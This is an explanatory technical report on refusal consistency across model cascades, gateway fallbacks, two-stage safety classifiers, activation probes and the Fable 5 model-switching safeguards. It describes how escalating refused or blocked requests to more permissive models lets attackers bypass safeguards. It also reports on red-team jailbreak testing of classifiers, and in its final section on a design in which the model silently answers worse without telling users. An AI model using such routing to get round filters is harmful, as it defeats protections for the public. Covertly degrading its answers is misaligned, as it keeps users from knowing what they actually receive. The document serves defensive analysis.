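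With reasoning models, confidence may be high even when repeated runs produce different outcomes. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied four open reasoning models and found that the decision to refuse depends on the preceding reasoning. When they fixed the reasoning text, the outcome varied much less between runs. A model can therefore refuse with apparent confidence in one run, then reason differently and answer the same request in another. Measuring agreement among repeated runs would reveal that uncertainty, but a confidence score computed from the final response could miss it.

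A format check would almost always reject a refusal, since an apology in prose is not a valid command or data record. *BudgetMLAgent* allows the model several tries before escalating, so a model that sometimes refuses gets several chances to comply.

### Stopping at a refusal or escalating it

A developer can avoid these accidents by detecting refusals separately and choosing what happens next. If a refusal ends the cascade, the first model's refusals are final because later models never receive those requests. If a refusal sends the request to the next model, the user gets a refusal only when every model refuses.

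Suppose the first model has a harmful compliance rate of 5% and an over-refusal rate of 10%, and the second has rates of 3% and 4%. To keep the calculation simple, assume that each model either refuses or answers in full, that every answer to a harmful request is harmful, and that the cascade accepts every answer. If refusals trigger escalation and the models' errors are independent, then

- harmful compliance rate = 1 − (1 − 0.05) × (1 − 0.03) = 7.85%
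- over-refusal rate = 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.4%.

| | Harmful compliance rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| First model alone, or refusal ends the cascade | 5% | 10% |
| Second model alone | 3% | 4% |
| Refusal escalates, errors overlap fully | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal escalates, errors independent | 7.85% | 0.4% |
| Refusal escalates, errors never overlap | 8% | 0% |

Full overlap means the first model answers every harmful request the second would answer and refuses every harmless request the second would refuse. Escalation then adds no harmful answers, but the cascade still gives more of them than the second model would alone. Under these assumptions, a cascade that escalates refusals cannot be safer than its most permissive model.

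The overlap between real models' errors has to be measured, and the way developers choose models may reduce it. Chen and colleagues' method skips combinations of models whose answers seldom differ, because a second model helps only when it gets right some questions that the first gets wrong. If models that differ on ordinary questions also refuse different requests, this selection brings the cascade closer to the 7.85% case.

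Whether escalation is worth the extra harm depends on the traffic. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. If the cascade stops at a refusal, it gives 5 harmful answers and 9,990 needless refusals. If it escalates refusals and the models' errors are independent, it gives about 8 harmful answers and 400 needless refusals. An operator might accept three more insulting jokes to help about 9,600 people with ordinary questions, but probably not three more sets of instructions for a weapon. The calculation also assumes that harmful requests are a random sample, whereas an attacker can keep sending whatever works. With escalation, the attacker only has to get past one model, and the service automatically sends each refused request to the next one.

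The difference can be much larger with real models, such as the strict Falcon3-7B and the permissive DeepSeek-R1-7B from the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas. On OR-Bench, a cascade that tried Falcon first, accepted all its answers and stopped at its refusals would give no harmful answers but refuse 9.47% of harmless requests. If it instead escalated Falcon's refusals to DeepSeek, it would refuse at most 0.26% of harmless requests but could answer up to 29.71% of harmful ones.

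Most cascades also escalate low-quality answers, which has the opposite effect when refusals end the cascade. For the two models in the table, if half of the first model's answers fail a quality check, those requests go to the second model, which may refuse them. The harmful compliance rate therefore falls to 5% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 3%) = 2.6%, and the over-refusal rate rises to 10% + 90% × 0.5 × 4% = 11.8%.

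### Does a longer cascade help?

Under the escalation rule, each additional model adds another chance of a harmful answer. In the example, adding a third model that complies with 3% of harmful requests and refuses 4% of harmless ones would raise harmful compliance from 7.85% to 10.6%. Over-refusal, already low, would fall from 0.4% to 0.016%.

On ordinary questions, allowing a cascade more than two models usually doesn't improve accuracy either. Bouchard tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on maths, general knowledge and code. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate on average than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not improve average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points. An operator who escalates refusals therefore has little reason to use more than two models.

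The confidence scores are part of the problem. Their ability to distinguish the first model's right answers from its wrong ones measured between 0.63 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. When Bouchard simulated confidence scores that reached 0.9 on this measure, a third model helped on four of five benchmarks, but only if the scores reflected the current model's own mistakes. When they also reflected how hard the question was for every model, the benefit disappeared, because the cascade escalated questions that later models also got wrong.

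A model may refuse because the request is harmful, in which case later models should refuse too, or because it misread a harmless request, in which case another model may help. An operator cannot tell which from the refusal alone. To escalate only mistaken refusals, the operator needs a separate signal about harm, such as a safety classifier. This classifier may itself be a cascade of classifiers that use different amounts of compute.

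Standard tests of escalation would not detect cases where the small model correctly refuses a request and the large model then gives a harmful answer. Pishehvar and colleagues call an escalation harmful when the small model was right and the large one is wrong. On school maths problems, 4.3% of escalations were harmful in this sense when the system escalated 56% of questions. The definition would also cover correct refusals that are overturned, but only if the test included requests a model should refuse and the grader marked those refusals as correct.

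### Fallbacks in API gateways

Many applications reach their models through an API gateway, software that passes requests to one or more providers. A gateway with a list of fallback models works like a cascade whose only check is whether the call succeeded. It determines this mostly from the HTTP status code, a number sent with every response. Codes in the 200s indicate success, while those in the 400s and 500s indicate errors.

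Zuplo's *Fallback Models* shows how the two settings described earlier, one for failures and one for spent quotas, can combine. If the quota fallback also fails, the request moves to the failure fallback, so one application may have three models with three refusal policies. The failure fallback takes over after timeouts, network failures, codes of 500 and above, and a few codes for temporary problems, including 429 (too many requests). But in the Messages format, which Claude uses, only a 429 moves the request, and only after two retries. A timeout may therefore change the model for one application but not for another.

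When a system falls back to a second model only if the first is unavailable, and outages are unrelated to what users ask, the formula for routers applies. If a tenth of requests reach the second model in the earlier example, the harmful compliance rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 3% = 4.8%. Sending refused requests to the second model can raise the rate above either model's own rate, because a harmful request gets a second try.

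A model's availability can depend on the request. A prompt that makes a reasoning model think for a long time is more likely to time out and go to the fallback model. When users share a quota, one person's heavy use can also change which model answers everyone else.

### When a refusal counts as an error

When a model refuses in ordinary text, most gateways pass the refusal to the user because the call succeeded. But if a provider's safety filter blocks the request, the outcome depends on how the provider reports the block.

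Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks a request on the newer Claude models, the response has status 200 and a stop reason of "refusal". A gateway that reacts only to error codes will pass this refusal to the application without trying another model. By contrast, EverWorker's *LLM API failing due to content management policy*, a software vendor's help page, shows a case where the filter on Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service blocked a prompt and returned a 400 error. A gateway that doesn't check the error's details can't distinguish this from a technical failure.

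The next table compares documented triggers. The results in the last two columns follow from the documentation and are not measurements.

| Gateway and setting | What triggers another model | Block sent as a 400 error | Refusal sent with status 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zuplo, failure fallback | selected errors and timeouts | returned to the application | returned to the application |
| Portkey, default | any code outside 200–299 | passed to the next model | returned to the application |
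| Alibaba Cloud | any code in the 400s or 500s | passed to the next model | returned to the application |
| OpenRouter, list of models | any error, including moderation flags | passed to the next model | passed on if OpenRouter treats it as a moderation refusal |
| LiteLLM, content-policy fallback | errors it recognises as content-policy violations | passed to the next model | passed on if a custom rule detects it |

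Portkey and Alibaba Cloud do not appear to single out moderation in these rules. Their fallbacks trigger on errors in general, so a blocked request also goes to the next model. Cloudflare could have the same effect, because by default it falls back when a model request returns an error. An operator who set up a fallback to handle outages may therefore have a system that also sends blocked requests to a second provider.

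Other settings are meant to pass blocked requests to another model. LiteLLM's *Fallbacks (Provider Failover)* describes a separate list of models for content-policy errors, with an example that switches from Azure OpenAI to Claude. OpenRouter's *Model Fallbacks* lists content-moderation refusals among the problems a second model can solve. Its example tries a Claude model first and then MythoMax, a small open model. OpenRouter switches between hosts of the same model by default, but it switches to a different model only if the developer supplies a list.

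Developers can also make a gateway react to the text of a refusal. An example from LiteLLM searches each response for the phrase "i don't think i can answer" and calls another model if it finds it. This rule would miss GPT-4o's usual refusal, "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." The search is also case-sensitive, so it would miss "I don't think I can answer" with normal capital letters. Escalation would then depend on how a refusal is worded, and a model update that changed a stock phrase could change which refusals the service escalates.

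Portkey lets developers attach their own checks, called guardrails, to a model. A failed check produces code 446 if Portkey denies the request and 246 if it lets the request through. In one of its recipes, a guardrail on an OpenAI model blocks any prompt longer than ten words, and the gateway sends the same prompt to Claude, which answers it. The length limit is a harmless stand-in for testing. If the guardrail checked for dangerous requests, Claude would receive exactly the requests that failed, with no check of its own. Another Portkey example scans Claude's output for an error message and falls back to GPT-4o on either code. The developer has to list 246 because the default rule counts it as a success.

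The same setting can have different triggers on different services. Anthropic's API has a "fallbacks" parameter that retries a request on another Claude model only after a safety classifier blocks it, and returns rate-limit and server errors to the application. OpenRouter accepts a parameter with the same name and format but also retries after rate limits and downtime. Moving an application from one service to the other therefore changes when requests reach the second model, even if the list of models stays the same.

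Developers who want refusals handled the same way everywhere need to detect them directly. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, advise checking the stop reason on every response, and warn that retry buttons and subagents often build their own requests and can omit the fallback setting. Anthropic recommends counting refusals separately because monitoring based on error rates will not show them. When a request falls back to another model, LiteLLM's logs record the model originally requested and the number of fallback attempts. An operator can use these records to find answers that came from a second model and check whether the first had refused.

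## Safety filters around a pool of models

A safety filter can refuse a harmful request even when the model that receives it would have answered. The filter combines a safety classifier with a rule for what to do when the classifier flags something. The simplest rule, which the examples below assume, is to refuse. Whether a filter makes refusals more consistent depends largely on its position, because a filter on one path doesn't affect requests that take other paths.

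### Where a filter can sit

```
BEFORE THE ROUTER   request -> filter -> router -> model A or B -> user

ON EACH MODEL       request -> router -> model A with filter A -> user
                                      -> model B with filter B -> user

ON THE OUTPUT       request -> router -> model A or B -> filter -> user
```

In the earlier example of the scam letter to a pensioner, the stronger model gets the request in the morning and refuses, while the weaker model gets it in the evening and would write the letter.

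A filter placed before the router flags the same request both times, so the user gets the same refusal. It covers every request sent through the router, including those that later fall back to another model, but not requests that software sends directly to a model. The filter runs before the letter is written, so it can only check the request. If the request doesn't mention the fraud, the filter may let it through, and the response again depends on which model receives it.

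When each model has its own filter, a request that is flagged when routed to a stronger model may pass when routed to a weaker one. The weaker model's filter may have a higher threshold or cover fewer subjects, or the model may have no filter. Separate filters let the operator guard more capable models more strictly, but the filter changes whenever the system switches models.

An output filter checks the letter after a model writes it. In the morning, the stronger model refuses, so there is nothing to flag. In the evening, the weaker model writes the letter and the filter withholds it. The filter checks responses from every path that ends at it, and it lets through harmless answers to alarming questions. However, the service still pays to generate the withheld letter, and if it displays text as the model writes, the user may see the opening lines before the filter flags them. Because models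 write differently, the same filter might catch one model's blunt letter and miss another's subtle one.

Operators can combine these positions. Anthropic's first system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for the user's input and another that read the output as the model produced it.

### What a filter does to the gap between models

If a filter catches a share k of the harmful requests on a path, and the model's harmful compliance rate is c, then

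harmful compliance rate of the path = (1 − k) × c.

In the earlier example, the stronger model had a rate of 10%, the weaker model had a rate of 20%, and the router sent 30% of harmful requests to the stronger one. Here is the effect of a filter that catches 90%.

| | Stronger model's path | Weaker model's path | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | 20% | 17% |
| Same filter on both | 1% | 2% | 1.7% |
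| Filter on the stronger model only | 1% | 20% | 14.3% |
| Filter on the weaker model only | 10% | 2% | 4.4% |

A shared filter reduces the gap between the paths from 10 percentage points to 1. A filter on the stronger model alone makes the service a little safer but widens the gap to 19 points.

The formula assumes that the model is as likely to refuse the requests the filter misses as any others. This is probably too optimistic, since a harmful request that seems innocent enough to pass the filter may also get past the model. A shared filter also wrongly blocks the same harmless requests on every path.

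### Which ChatGPT models had biology monitors

GPT-5 launched in August 2025 with a biology monitor on some of its models. According to OpenAI, a fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a reasoning model decides whether the response contains dangerous help and whether the user may see it. The system scans user messages, calls to external tools and the final answer.

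This monitor covered all traffic to GPT-5 thinking, including its Pro setting, and to the mini version of the thinking model. OpenAI did not list the fast model (GPT-5 main) or its mini version as covered. The monitor therefore still applied when a usage limit moved someone from the thinking model to its mini version, but a router that classified a biology question as easy could send it to a model that OpenAI had not listed as covered. The fast models may have had other filters.

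OpenAI's reason was that it had, as a precaution, classified GPT-5 thinking as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, its label for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. Nine months later, GPT-5.5 Instant became the first Instant model to receive the same label, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI also gave it the label in cybersecurity and added the corresponding safeguards in both fields.

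GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026 with three models: Sol, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as High in both fields but adapted the safeguards to each model's capabilities. According to the news article *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, all three share a fast classifier that scans every conversation. Sol and Terra also have a classifier that reads the model's internal activations and can pause a response while a separate reasoning model checks it. When OpenAI updated Sol and Luna in August, it kept the same safeguards.

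| Models | Biology safeguards |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 thinking, its Pro setting and its mini version | two-stage monitor on all traffic |
| GPT-5 main and its mini version | not named as covered |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | safeguards for a High model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | shared classifier and activation classifier |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | shared classifier |

These differences matter because monitors stop attacks that get past a model's own refusals. OpenAI reviewed 60 apparently successful jailbreaks of GPT-5 thinking from an outside testing platform. It concluded that the monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors. The UK AI Security Institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer, which OpenAI was fixing at the time.

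A filter can also make up for a model's weaknesses. On difficult prompts for sexual content, GPT-5.5 Instant gave disallowed output 19.4% of the time, compared with 14.3% for its predecessor. OpenAI relies on a separate filter to keep graphic material from users, but it ran these tests without its filters, so the published rates don't measure how often disallowed output reaches users.

### Why filters are themselves cascades

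A filter has to check every request, though nearly all of them are harmless. Running a large model on each would be expensive, while a small one makes more mistakes. Many services therefore use two stages. The first screens every request using little compute, and the second uses more compute but screens only what the first flags. The operator can set the first stage's threshold low because a flag there leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

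Let r₁ be the share of harmful requests that the first stage flags, and f₁ the share of harmless ones. Let r₂ and f₂ be the shares of those flagged requests that the second stage confirms. If h is the share of all requests that are harmful, and c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two checks, then

- harmful requests caught = r₁ × r₂
- harmless requests blocked = f₁ × f₂
- average cost per request = c₁ + [h × r₁ + (1 − h) × f₁] × c₂.

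Suppose the first stage flags 98% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage confirms 95% of the flagged harmful requests and 10% of the flagged harmless ones. The filter then catches 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1% of harmful requests and blocks 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, it would block about 93 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones.

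| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 99,900 |
| Flagged by the first stage | 98 | 4,995 |
| Blocked after the second stage | 93 | 500 |

If the first check uses 2% as much compute as the second, the average compute per request is 0.02 + 0.051 = 0.071, or about 7% of what running the second check on everything would use. But 84% of the blocked requests are harmless, because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones.

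The second stage can't recover what the first one misses, so this filter could never catch more than 98% of harmful requests. The values of r₂ and f₂ have to be measured on requests that the first stage flagged. The second-stage classifier might wrongly flag only 1% of all harmless requests but 10% of the harmless requests that reach it. An operator who put the 1% into the formula would underestimate the number of needless refusals by a factor of ten.

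OpenAI's biology monitor has the same structure, but its first stage detects biology in general rather than harm. That classifier caught 96.0% of biology conversations, and 73.7% of its flags were correct. The second stage, a reasoning monitor, caught 83.8% of dangerous content on a deliberately hard test set, and 64.7% of its flags were correct. Multiplying the two catch rates suggests that the full system would catch about 80% of dangerous content, but only if the content is as hard as that test set and the first stage misses dangerous biology as often as any other biology.

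### SafeRoute

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRoute*, trained a router that chooses between two guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or responses as harmful or safe. In one example, the small guard, Llama-Guard-3-1B, wrongly flagged an answer about where to hide a body in the video game *Hitman*, while the large guard, Llama-Guard-3-8B, correctly labelled it safe.

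SafeRoute's training label uses the stricter definition of need described earlier. An example is labelled 1 if the small guard is wrong and the large guard is right, and 0 otherwise. The researchers applied this rule to the training set of WildGuardMix, a public collection of labelled prompts and responses. Because few examples were labelled 1, the researchers had a language model write seven paraphrases of each example and labelled those the same way.

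The router is a small network that reads the small guard's internal representation of the text. This adds little computation, since the small guard has to process the text anyway. When the researchers used an outside text encoder instead, the router overfitted and did not generalise to new examples.

They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision P (the share of flags that are correct) and recall R (the share of cases found):

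F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On the WildGuardMix test set, the small guard scored 0.67 and the large one 0.71. A perfect router would have scored 0.81 while using the large guard for only 5.09% of examples. It would beat the large guard alone because it keeps the small guard's answer when only the small guard is right.

The real router had an average F1 score of 0.50 across six test sets at identifying the examples that needed the large guard. If precision and recall were equal, it would find half of those examples, and half of the examples it sent to the large guard would not need to go there. The main alternative was to use the large guard whenever the small one was uncertain, meaning that it put the probability of harm between about 11% and 89%. This method scored 0.35, because a small guard's uncertainty does not indicate whether the large guard would do better. But it outscored the router on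 one of the six sets, OpenAI's moderation data, by 0.42 to 0.35, and did so again on that set when the researchers replaced the large guard with Granite-Guardian-3-8B.

Lee and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage from bad routing:

SafeRoute's expected loss ≤ a perfect router's expected loss + M × √P(wrong choice),

where M is the typical size of the difference between the two guards' losses. Wrong choices therefore matter little when the guards nearly agree. The square root makes the guarantee weak, since a router that is wrong 4% of the time still has a factor of 0.2. More training data also can't close the gap completely if the router's input contains too little information about what the large guard knows. Lee and colleagues list this as a limitation. Adding the large guard's own representation improved accuracy but made the system slower than running the large guard on everything.

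Placed in front of a pool of models, SafeRoute would check a given request the same way whichever model answered it. It would also add a source of error, because its router can misjudge how difficult a request is. If the router rated a politely worded scam request as easy when only the large guard would recognise it, the small guard would let the request through to the pool.

### Constitutional Classifiers

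*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the second generation of Anthropic's filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained the filters on synthetic examples generated from a written list of what is allowed and forbidden. The filters cover only these weapons, so they would not stop the scam letter on any path.

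The first generation of classifiers judged the prompt and the response separately, and testers found harmful exchanges in which neither looked harmful alone. The new exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt and checks it repeatedly as the model writes. This took 50% more compute than the old system, so the researchers added a lighter first stage. It uses about a third as much compute as the second stage and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. The first stage therefore accounts for 0.33 / (0.33 + 0.10) = 77% of the total, which matches the reported share. The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, although a newer second-stage model alone accounted for a threefold reduction.

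The production version replaces the first stage with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations of the model that is answering. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Training it presents a problem, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to judge every token. A harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, and a standard method would penalise the probe for saying so. The researchers therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens and gave each position t a weight proportional to

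exp(average score at t / τ),

where τ controls how strongly the training concentrates on high scores. Positions that the probe considers harmless then count for very little. A confident false alarm counts heavily, as it should, since a single flag stops the response.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

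The second stage still uses the probe's output along with the classifier's because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which could affect biologists most.

To test each system, the researchers paid people to find one method that would make the guarded model answer eight dangerous questions. A "high-risk vulnerability" was a method that got answers to more than five of the questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

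| System | Cost relative to the first generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving is clear, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. Even if the production version were no more robust than the rebuilt first generation, testers would have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 independent attempts about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the payments and questions changed between tests. No tester found a method that made the production system answer all eight questions in that much detail.

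The refusal rate comes from a month in which the production filter scored real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the background. The probe passed 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, or fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges that reached the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system. Their rebuilt version of that system refused only 0.073%, so the newer design explains only a small part of the drop.

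In a pool, the Haiku classifier could apply one standard to every model, since it reads only text. The probe reads Sonnet 4.5's activations and would not work on another model's, so each model would need its own probe and threshold. The router's choice of model would then also determine the first-stage check, and different checks might flag different exchanges for closer review.

### Probes for Gemini

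In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied requests about cyberattacks. Harmful and harmless requests are harder to separate in this area because those from attackers can closely resemble those from defenders. The researchers trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and used them to judge only the user's input.

They trained the probes on short requests and multi-turn conversations, then tested them on different kinds of data, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. No prompt appeared in more than one of the training, validation and test sets. To choose a threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A false alarm on a harmless security question counted less than half as much as a missed attack.

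The table compares three classifiers. One is Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, instructed to classify the request. The other two are probes. The simple probe averages its score over the whole prompt, while the new probe calculates a weighted average for each stretch of ten tokens and takes the highest.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | New probe | Simple probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary short requests | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.05% |
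| False alarms, harmless security questions | 14.09% | 6.71% | 11.41% |
| Missed attacks, short requests | 8.58% | 8.58% | 13.69% |
| Missed attacks, very long prompts | 6.06% | 3.03% | 99.13% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 13.51% | 26.25% | 63.32% |

The simple probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averaged over the whole prompt, where hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens outweighed the attack. Using the highest-scoring stretch instead fixes this without training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much. But the new probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, three times its miss rate for short requests. A service that routes each turn separately has to give the filter the whole conversation to catch these attacks, and even then the filter may be weakest against them.

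The combined system divides the probe's scores into three zones. It passes requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and asks a language model about the rest. The formula for the share of harmful requests caught becomes

share in the top zone + share in the middle zone × r₂,

and the share of harmless requests blocked follows the same pattern. If the top zone contains 60% of harmful requests and 0.1% of harmless ones, and the middle zone contains 38% and 4.9%, the second stage from the earlier example gives 0.60 + 0.38 × 0.95 = 96.1% caught and 0.001 + 0.049 × 0.10 = 0.59% blocked. More harmful requests are caught because the second stage can no longer wrongly clear the most obvious ones, but it also can't correct the probe's most confident false alarms.

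Using the probe and consulting Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of requests gave a lower weighted error than using either alone, though the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. Kramár and colleagues estimated that this kind of combination costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything. The cost formula would suggest about 8%, so the two figures may describe different settings, or the requests sent to Flash may have been shorter than average. The probes did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The findings nevertheless informed filters that Google now runs on Gemini.

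Like Anthropic's probe, this one is specific to a single model. An operator could run every request through Gemini 2.5 Flash to get a score, which would make the check uniform but require processing each prompt a second time. The operator could instead train a probe for each model, but chance would then add to the differences between the probes. The researchers trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on the validation data, because results varied considerably from seed to seed. Two probes trained on the same examples for two models in a pool could therefore disagree about a borderline request even if the models themselves would treat it alike.

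## Changing the model when a request is flagged

When a filter flags a request, the service can send it to a different model instead of refusing it. Anthropic moves some requests from its strongest Claude models to weaker ones, so that a person planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon gets less help. OpenAI has moved delicate conversations in ChatGPT to models it considers more careful, to give people in distress better replies.

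Wrongly flagging a request also has different effects in the two designs. If Anthropic's filter wrongly flags a biology question, the person gets an answer from a less capable model, which hardly matters for school homework but may matter a lot for research. If OpenAI's system mistakes a gloomy joke for distress, the person may get an equally good answer in a different tone.

### How Fable 5 hands over a request

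On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small group of vetted organisations with some safeguards lifted, while Fable 5 went to the public with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's outputs to train a competing model). When one of these classifiers flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead. None of the classifiers covers fraud, so the request for a scam letter to a pensioner would stay with Fable 5, which would refuse or comply based on its own training.

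Switching models limits how much help a flagged request can get. On tests such as writing code that exploits a software flaw, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5, with its classifiers and fallback running, scored about the same as Opus 4.8. When Anthropic set the classifiers to block flagged requests, Fable 5 made no progress on cyberattack tasks. The fallback therefore gives an attacker more help than a refusal would, but it also gives other users an answer when their requests are flagged.

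The classifiers check everything the model reads, not only the latest message. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists memory, files, web search results and content from connected services. Someone who uploads a folder and asks about an invoice in it could trigger a switch because the folder also contains a report on malware. Two people could type the same question and get answers from different models because Claude remembers different things about them.

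When Fable's classifiers flag a request, the Claude app reruns it on an Opus model in the same conversation. The app displays a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back manually. Staying on Opus avoids repeated flags, because the flagged text remains in the conversation and Fable's classifiers would check it again at the next turn. Bricken and colleagues warn developers that sending the same conversation back to Fable will produce another refusal. A user who wants to return to Fable may have to edit the flagged message first.

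A single flag can therefore affect many replies. If a conversation has 40 messages and the classifier flags the fifth, Opus answers that message and the next 35, even if those 35 are all harmless.

Users can turn off automatic switching. If they do, the conversation pauses when a request is flagged, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

### Differences between the app and the API

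Developers who use Fable through Anthropic's API, the interface for other companies' software, have to set up the fallback themselves. If they don't, a flagged request gets a refusal. The same question can therefore get an answer from Opus in the Claude app and a refusal in another company's product that uses Fable.

Bricken and colleagues explain that once a conversation has fallen back to Opus, the API sends later turns straight to that model without marking the switch in the reply, although the usage record still shows which model answered. In software that runs several agents at once, only the agent that received the refusal moves to Opus while the others stay on Fable, so one job may involve both models.

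A classifier can also interrupt Fable partway through an answer. With the API's built-in fallback, the user keeps what Fable had already written and Opus continues from there. This is a smaller version of the problem with switching models mid-conversation, because Opus has to continue text it might have refused to start.

Opus has its own safeguards and may also block the request. In the app, the user can then edit the message and try again. In the API, the developer gets a refusal, which normally means that every model on the list refused. But the API also returns a refusal if Opus is overloaded or has reached a usage limit, and in that case the response names a model to try directly. Software that ignores this detail would record a safety refusal when the real cause was an overload or a usage limit, and the same request might succeed an hour later.

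### What the fallback rates count

Anthropic reported at launch that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of Fable sessions on average, with no fallback in the rest. A session can contain many requests, and it counts once whether the classifiers flag one of them or twenty, so the 5% is not the share of requests flagged.

Two much smaller figures are easy to confuse with Fable's overall fallback rate, but they count traffic instead of sessions. Anthropic estimated that its safeguards on the development of frontier language models would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their weapons filter flagged 0.05% of traffic to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

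A rate per request can look tiny and still produce a noticeable rate per session. If each request has the same independent chance p of a flag, then

share of sessions with a fallback = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where n is the number of requests in a session. With p = 0.05% and 100 requests, the result is 4.9%. With only 10 requests per session, p would have to be about 0.5% to reach 5%. A long coding session can easily involve a hundred requests, so "under 5% of sessions" and "a small fraction of a percent of requests" could both be true of one system.

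In practice, whether a request is flagged depends on what the user works on, so flags are not independent. At launch, most requests about biology and chemistry went to Opus 4.8. A virologist might therefore have seen a switch in nearly every session while a novelist never saw one, and the average would not show this difference. Prospective customers would learn much more from separate rates for different groups of users.

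The session rate also counts correct and mistaken flags together, so a 5% rate could mean that every flag stopped an attack or that nearly all of them interrupted ordinary work.

### How the filters changed after launch

The launch figure was soon out of date. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to both models, which required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

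Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), it explains that it deliberately launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked. It argues that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months while it developed a more precise filter. Its researchers then rewrote the classifier's list of what is allowed, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier.

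In Anthropic's own tests, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% across its products, and Fable could answer more questions about lab results, symptoms and biology lessons. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5. Anthropic therefore advised against relying on Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

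The company has described the 85% reduction in two ways. The August announcement applies it to all biology-related fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version of the model, applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If, for example, 80 of every 100 biology fallbacks had come from elementary questions and 20 from professional research, an 85% cut among the elementary ones would leave 12 of them plus the 20 research requests, reducing the total by only 68%. The two descriptions agree only if nearly all the fallbacks came from elementary questions, which is possible given how broad the first filter was.

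On either reading, the 85% doesn't apply to Fable's total fallback rate. If biology had caused 40% of all fallbacks, removing 85% of those would have reduced the total by 34%. The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous requests the new classifier misses. Anthropic verified that the classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research (work that could serve either medicine or weapons), but its announcement doesn't say what percentage of dangerous requests get through.

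Fable 5.1 brought a similar change for cybersecurity in September. Anthropic told users of its programming tool, Claude Code, to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cyber safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 search software for vulnerabilities, though it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. The same announcement describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives. But if the old rule covered searches for vulnerabilities, flagging them was correct at the time, so the classifier may have improved by less than that figure suggests.

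### The safeguards that users could not see

The fourth category, frontier language model development, began with a different safeguard. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, quoted the original passage from the system card. For requests such as designing the infrastructure to train a large model, Fable would still answer, but less effectively and without users knowing, rather than refuse or switch to Opus.

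The passage named three possible methods. The first was to modify the prompt before it reached the model. The second was a steering vector, a set of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The third was parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of weights to change how the model responds. Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to come from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

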